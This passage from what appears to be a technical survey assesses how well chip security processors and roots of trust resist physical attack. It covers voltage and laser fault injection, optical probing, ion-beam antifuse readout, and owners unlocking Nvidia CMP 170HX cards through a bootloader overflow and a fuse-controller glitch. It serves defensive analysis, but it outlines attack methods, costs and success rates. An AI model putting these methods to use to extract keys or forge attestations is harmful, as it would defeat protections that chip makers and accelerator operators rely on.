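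AMD offered firmware updates from December 2025 for another reported way to run code on EPYC secure processors (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*), even though this attack also needed physical access and AMD considered it out of scope. Updates are much less useful against the voltage glitches, because the vulnerable comparison is in ROM, which cannot be changed. Jacob and colleagues expected a proper fix to require new silicon.

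AMD is building stronger defences into some other products. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes the Versal TR, a programmable chip for customers such as defence contractors, with samples due in the second half of 2027. The chip improves an existing glitch detector and adds a second that can catch glitches on two supply rails at once. A second die covers the back of the main one. According to TechRadar, the announcement does not change the threat model for EPYC. AMD therefore appears able to offer physical protection on a large, complex chip when it expects customers to pay for it.

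The series is relevant to AMD's Instinct accelerators because they have a security processor of the same family. But no laboratory appears to have published a fault attack on an Instinct card, and the card's boot ROM or power supply may differ from those of the processors in these experiments.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) examines a chip more similar to Nvidia's accelerators, the Tegra X2, which combines CPU cores, a GPU and several small processors on one die. Nvidia sold it for robots and cars, and its customers included Tesla and Mercedes-Benz. One of the small processors, the Boot and Power Management Processor, runs the boot ROM and acts as the root of trust.

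The researchers found that the chip contains a second bootloader, which Nvidia uses for factory testing and disables with fuses before the chip reaches customers. A voltage glitch re-enabled it and let them run their own code with the highest privileges. They didn't have to break a signature check, because the factory bootloader bypasses the normal boot process. Theory predicts this kind of risk from debug and test functions.

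With this access, the researchers copied the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later firmware. Some of this material was in the boot ROM, which should be identical in every chip of the same design, so a successful attack on one chip can help an attacker with all the others. The researchers also describe a small hardware implant that could remain in the device and repeat the glitch at each start.

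After Nintendo used the previous model, the Tegra X1, in the Switch games console, several independent researchers used voltage glitches to make the chip skip the instruction that locks the boot ROM against reading, and others made it skip the signature check. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* examines whether the X1 was an exception and reports that its successor was vulnerable too.

Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that faults affected the X2 and earlier chips. It also told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. This makes it more plausible that the fault countermeasures on Hopper's feature list exist in hardware, but a Tegra is not a data-centre accelerator, and the H100 has a different boot chain. The X2 result is better evidence of what Nvidia overlooked in the 2010s than of how well its current products resist fault attacks.

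### Two laser pulses against a separate security chip

The DS28C36, a separate security chip from Analog Devices, has several known defences against faults, while the AMD and Tegra chips had few. It stores keys and data for other devices, supports secure boot, and has encrypted storage and an active shield over the die. Coinkite uses it in the Coldcard Mk4, a device that protects cryptocurrency keys. Abdellatif and Hériveaux attacked the chip in *DeepCover DS28C36* for Ledger, which makes competing devices.

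Researchers opened the chip's package from the back and aimed an infrared laser at the silicon while requesting a data page that they had locked. Several weeks of single pulses across the whole chip never produced the locked data. One fault made the chip return a different page, but that page held a public key that anyone could already read.

Abdellatif and Hériveaux then used a *t*-test, the method Saarinen used on Adam's Bridge, to look for what they were missing. They compared 100,000 recordings of the chip's power use with a page unlocked and 100,000 with the same page locked. The two groups differed at two moments before the chip reached its decision, so the chip was apparently checking the lock setting twice.

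The researchers obtained the locked page by firing a row of 11 laser pulses that covered both checks. They later reduced the row to two pulses, one for each check. With the laser in the right place, this worked 99% of the time, and they say the attack can be repeated within a day.

The second check forced the attackers to spend weeks on research, but it added almost no effort to each later attack. The checks were far from independent, because the same laser aimed at the same place could defeat both. The active shield did not prevent the attack either, as theory predicts when the attacker works from the side the shield doesn't cover.

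The attack worked on all 16 pages for user data but not on the pages with private keys. Whenever Abdellatif and Hériveaux requested one of those, the chip returned a fixed, unexplained value. The chip apparently protected these more important secrets differently, even though they were in the same memory as the user data.

The Coldcard divides the secrets an attacker needs among a microcontroller, the DS28C36 and a second security chip from Microchip. Abdellatif and Hériveaux call an attack on all three a hard challenge, although researchers had already broken the microcontroller and the Microchip chip separately. But an attacker can extract the secrets one at a time and keep each one, so the expected work for the three attacks adds rather than multiplies.

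### The RP2350 contest

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi invited the public to extract a secret from the one-time-programmable memory of its RP2350 microcontroller, for a prize that it later raised to $20,000. The boot ROM runs on the chip's ordinary processor cores, so the contest provides little evidence about physical separation. It is a useful test of active defences, because the chip had secure boot and glitch detectors that reset it when they sensed a disturbance.

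Raspberry Pi announced four winning entries in January 2025, and three of them used faults. Aedan Cullen disturbed the supply of the one-time-programmable memory while the chip was reading its security settings. The chip misread them and switched on processor cores and debug access that the settings should have disabled permanently. Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to turn an ordinary restart into a special type that runs code already in memory without checking its signature. Kévin Courdesses fired a laser just before the signature check, so that the chip checked different data from the firmware it was about to run. The fourth entry read the antifuses of the one-time-programmable memory directly.

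The entries succeeded because a detector catches only the disturbances it was built to sense. Cullen's attack used a power supply other than the one that feeds the processor cores, and a laser can affect a few transistors without moving the supply voltage much. The RP2350's detectors also only reset the chip, so contestants could retry as often as they liked. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a revised version with boot ROM and hardware changes to block the fault attacks. Because the chip costs about a dollar, contestants could destroy many specimens, and the company could replace the design within a year. Attackers could not destroy as many accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and manufacturers could not replace the design as quickly, because accelerators stay in service for several years.

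### Failed attacks and the published record

*Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845* reports a failed attack, which researchers rarely publish. Ambre Iooss tried to run unsigned code on this Qualcomm chip, which is used in phones and robots, with secure boot switched on. She analysed the boot process, simulated faults and then tried the attack on the real hardware. Her failure might be due to good countermeasures in the chip, or to a method or settings that another team could improve on.

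Reports of failed attacks are much more useful if they include the number of attempts. After *N* attempts with no successes, the success rate is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. So 100,000 failures would put it below 0.003%, but only for the settings the researcher tried. With too few attempts, a weak chip can look strong. At the success rate Buhren and colleagues measured on Zen 3, a researcher who already had the right settings and stopped after 1,000 attempts would have had a 28% chance of having no successes.

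Most failed attacks are never published, so the published record cannot be used to estimate what share of security processors would withstand a competent team. Researchers also tend to choose products that are popular, cheap or already suspected of being weak. Both biases make security chips look easier to break than they are. Successful attacks can stay secret too, so the lack of a published laboratory fault attack on a current data-centre accelerator is only weak evidence of resistance, especially as owners have reported glitching Nvidia's older GA100.

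The table summarises the published attempts. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Target | Degree of separation | Method | Equipment cost | Success rate | Asset lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | On-die security processor, regulator on the board | Voltage glitch | About $42 | 0.13% to 0.20% per attempt | Attestation keys, virtual machines' memory |
| AMD Ryzen, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | On-die security processor, regulator on the board | Voltage glitch | About $195 | 2 to 3 hours per new machine | Everything the firmware TPM protects |
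| AMD Ryzen 8600G, Zen 4 | On-die security processor | Voltage glitch | – | – | Secure boot, possibly the firmware TPM's secrets |
| Nvidia Tegra X2 | On-die boot processor | Voltage glitch | Low | – | Boot ROM, firmware decryption keys, control of boot |
| Analog Devices DS28C36 | Separate chip | Two laser pulses | – | 99% at the right spot; none with single pulses | Locked user data, but no private keys |
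| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | None; boot ROM runs on the main cores | Voltage glitches, laser | – | – | Secret in one-time-programmable memory |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 845 | – | Fault injection | – | No success | None |

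## Laboratory probing and imaging of the silicon

An attacker who can see inside a working chip doesn't need to cause faults in it. Accelerator dies sit face down, so the best view is from the back, and a mesh in the wiring layers doesn't cover that side. Silicon blocks visible light but transmits near-infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres, so an attacker who removes the cooler and lid and thins the silicon can reach the transistors with a laser. According to TechRadar, companies have generally defended this side at the board or enclosure level, for example by embedding the electronics in hard resin (potting).

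### Reading signals with a laser

In optical probing, the attacker focuses an infrared laser on a small spot through the back of the chip and measures the reflected light, which varies with the voltage on the transistors there. The variation is tiny, so the attacker usually has to make the chip repeat the same operation many times and average the results.

A related technique, laser logic state imaging, reads static data. The attacker stops the chip's clock and adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. Transistors that are on affect the reflected light differently from those that are off, so a register holding a 0 looks different in the image from one holding a 1.

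*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) used this technique to challenge masking's assumption that an attacker can observe only a few values at once. A single image can show both shares of a masked secret, which the attacker then combines with one exclusive-or operation. Masking multiplied the number of traces by 100 or 10,000 in the theoretical examples for power analysis, but against imaging it only doubles the number of registers the attacker has to find.

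### Decrypted data on AMD's programmable chips

Two results from 2026 show what optical probing can do to AMD's 7-series FPGAs, which are commercial chips made on a 28-nanometre process. An FPGA loads its circuit description from a file called a bitstream, which manufacturers encrypt so that competitors cannot copy the design.

Seifert, Paar and colleagues (*Leakback CRC*, 2026) recovered the decrypted design by exploiting a reliability feature. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory, so the chip can repeatedly read the whole memory to check for errors. It reads the data unencrypted, and the repetition is ideal for laser measurement. The team reconstructed the full circuit but could not recover data that changes while the chip runs, because the check skips it.

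AMD's bulletin *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (10 February 2026) describes the same weakness and places it outside the threat model for these chips. TechRadar links the bulletin to *Leakback CRC*, but AMD credits seven other researchers, so two groups may have found the weakness independently.

The second attack targets a port through which a running FPGA can replace part of its own circuit. Some customers encrypt these updates with a cipher they build into the FPGA's programmable logic. The decrypted update then crosses the port, where Antonio Saavedra, who also worked on *Leakback CRC*, read it with a laser. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) advises customers to treat attacks by someone who physically possesses the device as out of scope for bitstream confidentiality. For higher-risk deployments, it suggests tamper-evident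 or tamper-responsive enclosures, coatings and potting.

Both attacks read data after decryption rather than breaking a cipher, and a root of trust also has to move decrypted secrets around. Caliptra's hardware engine decrypts the chip's secret at boot and writes it into the key vault, which hides the secret from all software but may not protect it from laser probing. However, an attacker could measure this transfer only once per boot. If each of 32 wires needed 10,000 repetitions and a restart took four seconds, the measurements would take about 15 days. These numbers are illustrative, but having to restart the chip for each measurement makes such a secret harder to read than data that the chip rereads continuously.

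### Wires between dies

Splitting a design into several dies makes its signals easier to probe with a laser. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) describes laser probing of AMD's VU9P, an FPGA with several 16-nanometre dies side by side in one package. A signal that leaves a die needs a driver, a group of transistors strong enough to push it through the longer wire. The experimenters located these drivers and found them easier to probe than circuits inside a die.

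An attacker who takes the package apart can also make electrical contact with the links. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that the attacker can then read back the unencrypted configuration, because the chip treats the links as internal. AMD believes its mitigation protects against this. Both results weaken the case for putting a root of trust on its own die in the accelerator's package, unless the dies encrypt the messages between them. The package keeps board-level probes away from the links, but an attacker with a failure-analysis laboratory can still reach them.

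### Freezing a root of trust before it can react

Laser logic state imaging needs the chip's state to stay constant, and a well-designed root of trust should erase its secrets if somebody interferes with its clock or power. *Chypnosis* (2025) showed how to get around this defence on 28-nanometre AMD FPGAs. If the supply voltage drops quickly to the right level, the logic stops switching, including the circuits that should erase the secrets, but the registers and memory keep their contents. AMD concedes in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that the attacker then has unlimited time to extract the data.

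One target of the attack in *Chypnosis* was OpenTitan, running on an FPGA. *Researchers uncover new security vulnerability in FPGA chips*, an account from the research centre CASA in Bochum, reports that the attack bypassed OpenTitan's alert handler, the part that should respond to physical threats. *Chypnosis* also reports reading secrets from one of OpenTitan's masked cryptographic blocks, despite clock and voltage sensors on the chip.

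This is the most direct published evidence on how well a separated root of trust resists imaging, and it is unfavourable. The block had its own processor, masked cryptography and a hardware alarm system, but lowering the supply voltage disabled the alarm while preserving the secrets. However, the FPGA's sensors and power network differ from those of a finished OpenTitan chip, whose analogue sensors could respond faster. The researchers also built an improved clock detector that withstood the attack.

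Cold can have a similar effect. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes cooling chips from AMD and Microchip with liquid nitrogen. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) report that the clock on one AMD chip stopped, but the signal that should have indicated the failure didn't change. They recommend alarm circuits that can erase secrets without a clock tick.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

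A key in one-time-programmable memory persists without power, so an attacker can read it from an unpowered chip. The fourth winning entry in the RP2350 contest did this, while the other three induced faults. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive, describes the method.

The RP2350 stores its keys in antifuses designed by Synopsys and made on TSMC's 40-nanometre process. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and the chip writes a 1 by breaking down an insulating layer so that current can pass. This layer is so thin that an ordinary electron microscope cannot show the damage. A more powerful type can show it, but Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Manufacturers therefore marketed antifuses as highly secure,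 and at least one well-known testing firm assumed that nobody could read them.

Zonenberg and colleagues measured the antifuses' electrical behaviour instead of trying to photograph the damage left by programming. They dissolved the package, polished away most of the wiring and scanned the exposed contacts with a focused ion beam, which deposits positive charge. The charge drains away through a programmed antifuse, so its contact looks bright. If the antifuse is unprogrammed, the charge stays and holds back the electrons that form the image, so the contact looks dark. One scan covers many bits, and software can read them from the image.

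The team needed two practice chips and about three days to match each contact to its memory address. After that, an attacker needs only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with the beam. A focused-ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or about $400 with an operator. The researchers read one of the memory's 24 sections in about an hour. At that pace, scanning all 24 with an operator would cost just under $10,000, less than the price of one data-centre accelerator.

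The method is limited because two antifuses share each contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. If the second antifuse of each pair is unused, the attacker gets the whole key. If it holds a bit of another random key, a dark contact still reveals that both bits are 0, but a bright one leaves three possibilities. About 176 bits of uncertainty then remain in a 256-bit key, far too many to search. An owner can protect the key better by storing the opposite of each bit in the second antifuse, so that every contact looks bright. Zonenberg and colleagues are working on ways to read the two antifuses separately, and they expect that a refined method could probably defeat this defence.

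Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* confirms that the revised chip, which blocks the fault attacks, does not fix this weakness. The company calls the readout painstaking and expensive, and has promised guidance on storing secrets so that even a complete readout would not expose them.

On an H100, the equivalent target would be the private identity key. Reading it would destroy the accelerator, but the attacker could still use the key to forge attestations. Nvidia's public descriptions don't specify what kind of fuse holds the key, so it is unclear whether this exact method would work.

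Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the stored secret and building the cryptographic circuit from ordinary logic, so that an attacker has to find and reverse-engineer that circuit among millions of gates. Caliptra also keeps its secret encrypted in the fuses and decrypts it in hardware. Physical separation makes the cryptographic circuit easier to find, because the attacker needs to search only the gates in the security block. The fuse memory is easy to find in any design, since its regular pattern stands out from the surrounding logic.

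### Cutting and adding wires

A stronger ion beam can also change the circuit by cutting wires or depositing metal to add new ones. Chip makers use such edits to test a correction before paying for new production masks. An attacker could try to use the same technique to disconnect a signature check or reconnect a debug port that the manufacturer has disabled.

A mesh over the front of the chip makes this harder, but *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes two ways around it. The first is to drill a narrow hole between the mesh wires. The important property of the hole is its aspect ratio, which is its depth divided by its width. At a ratio of 10, a hole 5 micrometres deep is half a micrometre wide. The second is to deposit a bridge between two points on the same mesh wire and then cut out the section between them, so that the sensor still detects an unbroken wire.

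Editing chips is less useful than extracting keys to an attacker who wants to compromise many machines, because each chip needs its own edit and has to work afterwards. The attacker would also have to repackage each accelerator with working cooling.

### Whether small features protect newer chips

All of these results come from chips at 16 nanometres or above, while the H100 and its successors use 5-nanometre-class or newer processes. One argument is that such small features rule out ion-beam editing. Transistors on these processes are thin vertical fins packed closely together, and the ions scatter after they enter the material. The damaged area is therefore wider than the beam and covers more neighbouring circuitry as the features shrink.

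However, finer beams exist that can aim at a single wire. *Defense-in-Depth* gives a precision of 5 nanometres for modern machines such as the ZEISS ORION NanoFab. The features on a "5-nanometre" process are also larger than the name suggests, with gates repeating about every 50 nanometres and the finest wires about every 30. An attacker who works from the back of the chip can reach the transistors without cutting through the wiring.

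The published figure therefore contradicts the claim that feature size makes editing physically impossible. It doesn't prove that the edited chip would work, because a tool that removes material precisely can still damage a wider area underneath, and the attacker also has to find the right wire among billions. No public experiment appears to have changed the root of trust of a 5-nanometre chip this way. Manufacturers need to repair and diagnose their own prototypes, so suitable equipment probably exists in industrial laboratories, and a state could plausibly get access to it.

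Light is much coarser than an ion beam. The smallest distance *d* that a microscope can resolve is roughly:

*d* = *λ* / (2 × NA)

Here *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. NA cannot exceed 1 in air, so 1,300-nanometre light can resolve details no smaller than about 650 nanometres. A lens pressed against the silicon can raise NA to about 3.5 and reduce *d* to roughly 190 nanometres. That distance spans nearly four gates in a row on a 5-nanometre process, compared with one or two at 28 nanometres. A memory cell at 5 nanometres is only about 145 nanometres across, so neighbouring cells would blur together. Registers are larger and should be easier to tell apart.

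Visible light would roughly halve the distance again, but it passes through only a very thin layer of silicon. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) cites 2015 work on probing with visible light through 10 micrometres of silicon, and other 2015 work on finding faults optically at 10 nanometres and beyond. Thinning an 800-square-millimetre accelerator to 10 micrometres and cooling it while it runs would be difficult.

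Fuse reading may transfer best to other chips, because the attacker has to distinguish only the contacts, not the transistors beneath them. Zonenberg and colleagues say the physics applies to many manufacturers, processes and antifuse designs, but they tested only one design, at 40 nanometres.

| Technique | Process of the attacked chip | State of the chip during the attack | What the attacker gets | Main obstacle at 5 nm |
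|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical probing | 28 nm; 16 nm for links between dies | Running, repeating an operation | Data in motion | One laser spot covers several transistors |
| Laser logic state imaging | 28 nm | Powered but frozen | Contents of registers | Neighbouring cells blur together |
| Ion-beam reading of antifuses | 40 nm | Off, and destroyed | Stored keys | Smaller contacts, untested fuse designs |
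| Ion-beam editing | No published attack on a root of trust | Off during the edit, then has to work | Control over a check or setting | Damage around the cut |

### Power wiring on the back

Intel and TSMC are moving the power wiring of their newest processes to the back of the chip, to leave more room for signals on the front. This metal blocks a laser aimed at the back of the chip. An attacker cannot simply remove it, because optical probing requires a powered chip and the transistors would lose their supply.

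Backside power delivery also turns the chip over. In the usual arrangement, the side with the power wiring faces the circuit board, and the signal wiring lies under a supporting layer of silicon on the cooler's side. An attacker who removes the cooler would reach the signal wiring first, so a mesh in its upper layers would again be in the way. Designers would still have to build that mesh, and an attacker could try the drilling and bridging methods on it. Backside power also does little to stop an attacker from reading fuses, since this can be done with the chip unpowered. And it cannot help accelerators already in service, which have bare silicon on the back.

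### Shields on the back of the chip

A manufacturer can also deliberately shield the back of the chip. TechRadar describes a shield that the French institute CEA-Leti presented in 2017, a winding metal track between layers of polymer. Disturbing the track typically makes the chip erase data. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such shields are highly effective but expensive, and that each product needs its own version.

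AMD wants to sell such protection as a standard part. In its Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, a second die covers the whole back of the compute die with sensors. The chip does not start if somebody tampers with the second die or removes it. AMD also advertises "cryptographic binding" between the two dies without explaining the term. TechRadar takes it to mean that each second die works only with its own compute die, which would stop an attacker from replacing the second die with another. Each model has an unprotected counterpart with the same logic and connections, so customers can design with the unprotected version now and switch later.

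Nobody outside AMD has been able to test the shield, because samples are not due until the second half of 2027. AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. It has not publicly linked to the document that specifies them. AMD's claim to be the first to build backside protection into a chip of this kind is based on its own comparison with competitors.

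Refusing to start is a good response to a laser attack, which needs a live chip. It wouldn't stop an attacker who reads antifuses with an ion beam, because that attacker has already accepted the loss of the chip. The shield would help there only if part of the key were absent from the compute die. For especially sensitive products, Zonenberg and colleagues also mention keeping the key in battery-powered memory and erasing it when a sensor detects tampering. The erasure would have to finish before the attacker could freeze the chip the way *Chypnosis* did.

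Sensors also have to stay accurate for years. Cetin and colleagues artificially aged an AMD FPGA for 535 hours with heat, a raised supply voltage and a heavy workload. The output of one delay-based sensor, measured under the same conditions each time, fell by 44%, while another drifted by only 2.6%. The chip's built-in temperature sensor stopped giving valid readings by the 36-hour measurement, and the team saw no alarm. These conditions were harsher than normal use, but accelerators also run hot under heavy load. An alarm threshold that the manufacturer sets on a new chip may therefore need correcting later, and an attacker might try to abuse that process.

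### Covering the whole die or isolating one block

A shield over the whole die protects things that an isolated root of trust cannot, including the weights in the compute cores, the debug wiring and the circuits that act on the root of trust's decisions. If only the security block has a shield, an attacker can probe the decrypted weights elsewhere on the die. Sensors confined to the block can also miss an attack on another part of the die. Cetin and colleagues point out that a voltage disturbance can travel through the power network to one area without affecting a sensor in another.

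A shield over only the fuses, the security block and the wires between them could protect an identity key nearly as well as a full cover. Separation makes this practical by keeping those parts close together. A small shield also interferes less with cooling. An H100 can give off up to 700 watts, most of it through the back of the die, where a full cover would sit. AMD's protected chips are variants of a series for edge devices, so even a favourable independent test in 2027 would not show whether a data-centre accelerator built the same way could be kept cool.

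## Case reports: Nvidia accelerator chips unlocked by their owners

Owners of Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card built on a data-centre accelerator die, have removed the manufacturer's limits in two ways, neither of which required opening the chip's package. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which describes a software attack on the chip's security processor. A researcher known as Kate later built on his work and reported that a voltage glitch had let her permanently rewrite the chip's configuration.

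### The card and its limits

Nvidia released the card in 2021 for mining Ethereum, which needed fast memory more than fast arithmetic. The card uses the GA100, the same die as the A100, which was then Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU (niconiconi, *All GB/s without FLOPS*). Nvidia made the cards from dies that fell short of the A100's requirements.

The full die has 128 compute units (streaming multiprocessors). Nvidia enables 108 of them on an A100 and 70 on the mining card. Software could use only 8 or 10 GB of the mining card's memory, although the package contained several times as much. The card ran one common type of arithmetic at 2% of the A100's speed. Fuses set some of these limits, which firmware reads and enforces. Nvidia also left out the capacitors for 12 of the 16 data lanes to the server, so restoring those lanes requires soldering.

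Few owners had a reason to attack these limits in 2021. Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, and second-hand cards eventually sold for as little as $250. Four years later, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory made the hidden capacity valuable, but Nvidia could no longer change the silicon. The price passed $1,000 after the first unlock.

### Pry's attack on the security processor

Pry attacked a Falcon, a small processor that Nvidia places in many parts of its GPUs. According to hexkyz (2021), each Falcon has its own core and separate memories for code and data, and some have a secure coprocessor for cryptography. The Linux kernel's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* lists SEC2 and the GSP among the Falcons on GPUs up to Ampere, the GA100's generation. A Falcon that checks firmware therefore fits the description of an on-die root of trust.

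Falcons run code at different levels of privilege. According to comments in the Linux kernel's source code, unsigned code gets no privileges and "light-secured" code gets some. A Falcon can enter light-secured mode only from "heavy-secure" mode, in which it checks the new code's signature. vbe0201's *how not to provide secure access to a secret* describes how the hardware reserves certain registers and resources for signed code. Nintendo relied on this restriction after attackers took over the Switch's start-up process, having a Falcon decrypt and authenticate the console's bootloader with secrets that the attackers could not reach.

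King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) describes how Pry got into heavy-secure mode without forging a signature. He loaded a genuine Nvidia bootloader. To check the signature on the next piece of firmware, the bootloader copies that signature from the server into the Falcon's memory. The attacker controls the field that gives the signature's length, and the bootloader doesn't check that the data will fit. An overlong signature therefore overwrites the memory next to it, including the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends.

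Programmers have a standard defence against such overflows, the "canary" in the title of Pry's paper. When a function starts, it puts a copy *c* of a secret reference value *g* next to the return address. Before it returns, it checks that:

*c* = *g*

An overflow that reaches the return address also changes *c*, so the check should fail. But the Falcon's compiler put *g* at the end of the ordinary data area, where the same overflow could overwrite it. Pry filled the whole area with one repeated value, replacing *c*, *g* and the return address. The check then compared two copies of the same value and passed.

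Isolating the security processor made the attack harder to develop, because nobody outside can read a Falcon's memory in heavy-secure mode. Pry got around this with a simulator that reproduced the bootloader's behaviour cycle by cycle. The simulation was exact because the firmware had no interrupts, parallel tasks or dynamic memory allocation. Randomising the memory layout at each start would have made the bootloader's behaviour much harder to predict.

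With heavy-secure privileges, Pry gave the server's software access to the chip's fuse-override registers. The chip uses the values in these registers instead of the values of its fuses, so he could lift the limits without burning any fuses. The register values survive an ordinary reset or a driver reinstall because that part of the chip stays powered. They would presumably disappear if somebody unplugged the card.

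### What the software unlock restored

Accounts of the results disagree. King of Computer Media reports that the speed of one type of 32-bit arithmetic rose about 31 times, from 0.39 to 94 trillion operations a second, but 94 is about 240 times 0.39. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had rented eight unlocked cards in July 2026 measured 12.6 trillion, 32 times the locked speed, so the 94 is probably a mistake.

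Sources also disagree about how much memory can be unlocked. King of Computer Media reports that Pry expanded a 10 GB card to 80 GB and confirmed the capacity by writing different values across all the addresses and reading them back. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* covers CMP Unlocker, a public tool based on Pry's paper. It gives 64 GB for the 8 GB version and 40 GB for the 10 GB version, but says user feedback had confirmed only the 40 GB figure. The forum user's cards had 64 GB each, so at least two of these capacities were available in practice.

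Some limits remained. The forum user found that 8-bit integer arithmetic was still 3.7 times slower than 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it is twice as fast. Pry found no way to enable the memory's built-in error correction or the faster versions of the link to the server, but he did not claim that this was impossible.

Pry got past the security processor's logical isolation by sending malformed data through an interface that the processor had to keep open. He never disturbed or measured the hardware, so physical separation was irrelevant to his attack. Moving the same firmware to its own chip would not have removed the flaw, because that chip would still have had to accept a signature from the server. An external chip that checked firmware signatures would not have stopped him either, because the bootloader's signature was genuine.

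Nvidia could fix the bootloader, but an owner who wants the unlock can keep using the old version unless the chip rejects it. Such an owner has no reason to install an update that makes the chip do so.

### Kate's attack on the fuse controller

Kate started from Pry's work and changed the fuses themselves. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, she briefly disturbed the GPU's supply voltage while the chip was starting, using a small circuit board that interfered with the signals between the GPU and its voltage regulator. The EPYC boards also exposed the regulator's control signals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed Kate's circuit board, which suggests that attackers now need less skill in electronics than the earlier laboratory work required.

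The Tom's Hardware article *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* identifies the fuse controller as the circuit that failed. The controller manages 16,384 fuses, which configure the memory, the individual compute units, the links to other chips and the video hardware. An owner can normally read these fuses but not write them. The glitch put the controller into a state where its security flags permitted writing. Kate could then burn new fuses, and she kept compute units already marked as defective switched off.

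Write access would have been much less useful if the fuses had followed a stricter rule. Burning a fuse changes a 0 to a 1 and can never change it back. Let *b* be the pattern of burned fuses, *b*′ the same pattern with more fuses burned, and *F* the set of features that a pattern allows. A safe scheme guarantees that:

*F*(*b*′) ⊆ *F*(*b*)

Kate reports that the GA100 breaks the rule that burning more fuses can remove features but never add any. For example, one fuse could disable a block of memory and a second could override the first, though Nvidia's actual layout may differ. A manufacturer might include the second fuse to correct mistakes in production.

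A designer who needs a setting that can be either "allowed" or "forbidden" can store it in two fuses, as 10 or 01 respectively. An owner who burns the remaining fuse gets 11, which the chip can treat as tampering. This would stop the permanent unlock but not every glitch. In the RP2350 contest, Aedan Cullen left the settings unchanged and made the chip misread them. An attacker who does that has to repeat the fault every time the chip starts, whereas Kate needed to succeed only once per card.

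Kate's attack worked because a glitch defeated the fuse controller's write lock and the fuse scheme let someone with write access enable extra features. Neither account contains any sign that the glitch broke the security processor.

Kate bypassed the security processor's physical separation by attacking the fuse controller, a different circuit on the same die. The controller shared a supply line with the rest of the GPU, and her board could disturb this line from outside. Isolating the security processor more thoroughly would not have helped unless the same barrier had also enclosed the fuse controller. A separate regulator inside the chip might have made the controller harder to glitch.

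| | Pry | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Software on the server | The card, opened and modified |
| What failed | Firmware of the security processor | Write lock of the fuse controller; fuse scheme |
| Change to the chip | Values in override registers | Burned fuses, permanent |
| Physical separation | Irrelevant | Bypassed |
| Design change that would have blocked it | A length check in the bootloader | A write lock that withstands glitches, or fuses that can only restrict |

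The last row shows that the two weaknesses needed separate fixes, because a stricter fuse scheme does not block the use of override registers, nor does a corrected bootloader prevent a glitch in the fuse controller.

### How reliable the glitch was

TechRadar reports that Kate took between one and 48 hours per card and that some of the tuning was specific to each card. Of the ten cards she examined, nine had 80 GB of working memory after the modification and one had 64 GB, according to Tom's Hardware. Defective memory in that card, rather than a failure of the glitch, probably explains the smaller figure.

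If the glitch worked on all ten cards, as these figures imply, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Neither account gives the number of attempts per card, so nobody can directly compare the attack's success rate with those on AMD's EPYC processors. The attack takes up to two days per card, longer than the few hours the firmware-TPM attack took. But the owner of a mining card can leave the equipment running, and the result is permanent.

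The unlocked cards had between 120 and 126 working compute units, compared with 108 on an A100. Kate measured about 85.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second on an unlocked card, 18% more than the roughly 72.5 trillion for an A100. A card with 126 units has 17% more units than an A100, which would explain nearly all of the speed gain.

The claim that the card is faster than an A100 rests on that one benchmark, which didn't use the tensor cores, the specialised circuits that perform most of the computation in training and running AI models. TechRadar reports that Kate had not tested error correction, the video engines or the feature that divides a GPU among several users. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, still needed further work on the board. Tom's Hardware says her best card has "the full feature set", but TechRadar's account is more credible because it identifies the functions Kate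 herself marked as untested.

Error correction matters most for serious use of these cards. Nvidia built them from rejected dies, and without working error correction a faulty memory cell could corrupt a long calculation without being detected.

The glitch also didn't replace the software attack completely. Owners still need CMP Unlocker to make Nvidia's drivers use the restored hardware.

Kate's result has some support from others. She told Nvidia's product security team about the flaw and published after another researcher had found it independently. DonanımHaber's *5 dolarlık Raspberry Pi ile Nvidia ekran kartının 80 GB belleği açıldı*, a Turkish news report, describes how two cards were unlocked on successive days using her method and a $5 microcontroller board. Together, the cards had 160 GB of memory and reportedly ran a large DeepSeek language model at 90 tokens a second. DonanımHaber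 also claims that NVLink was active, but cautions that the results need independent testing.

According to TechRadar, Nvidia has made no public comment. The company can do little about cards already sold, since the flaw is in the silicon.

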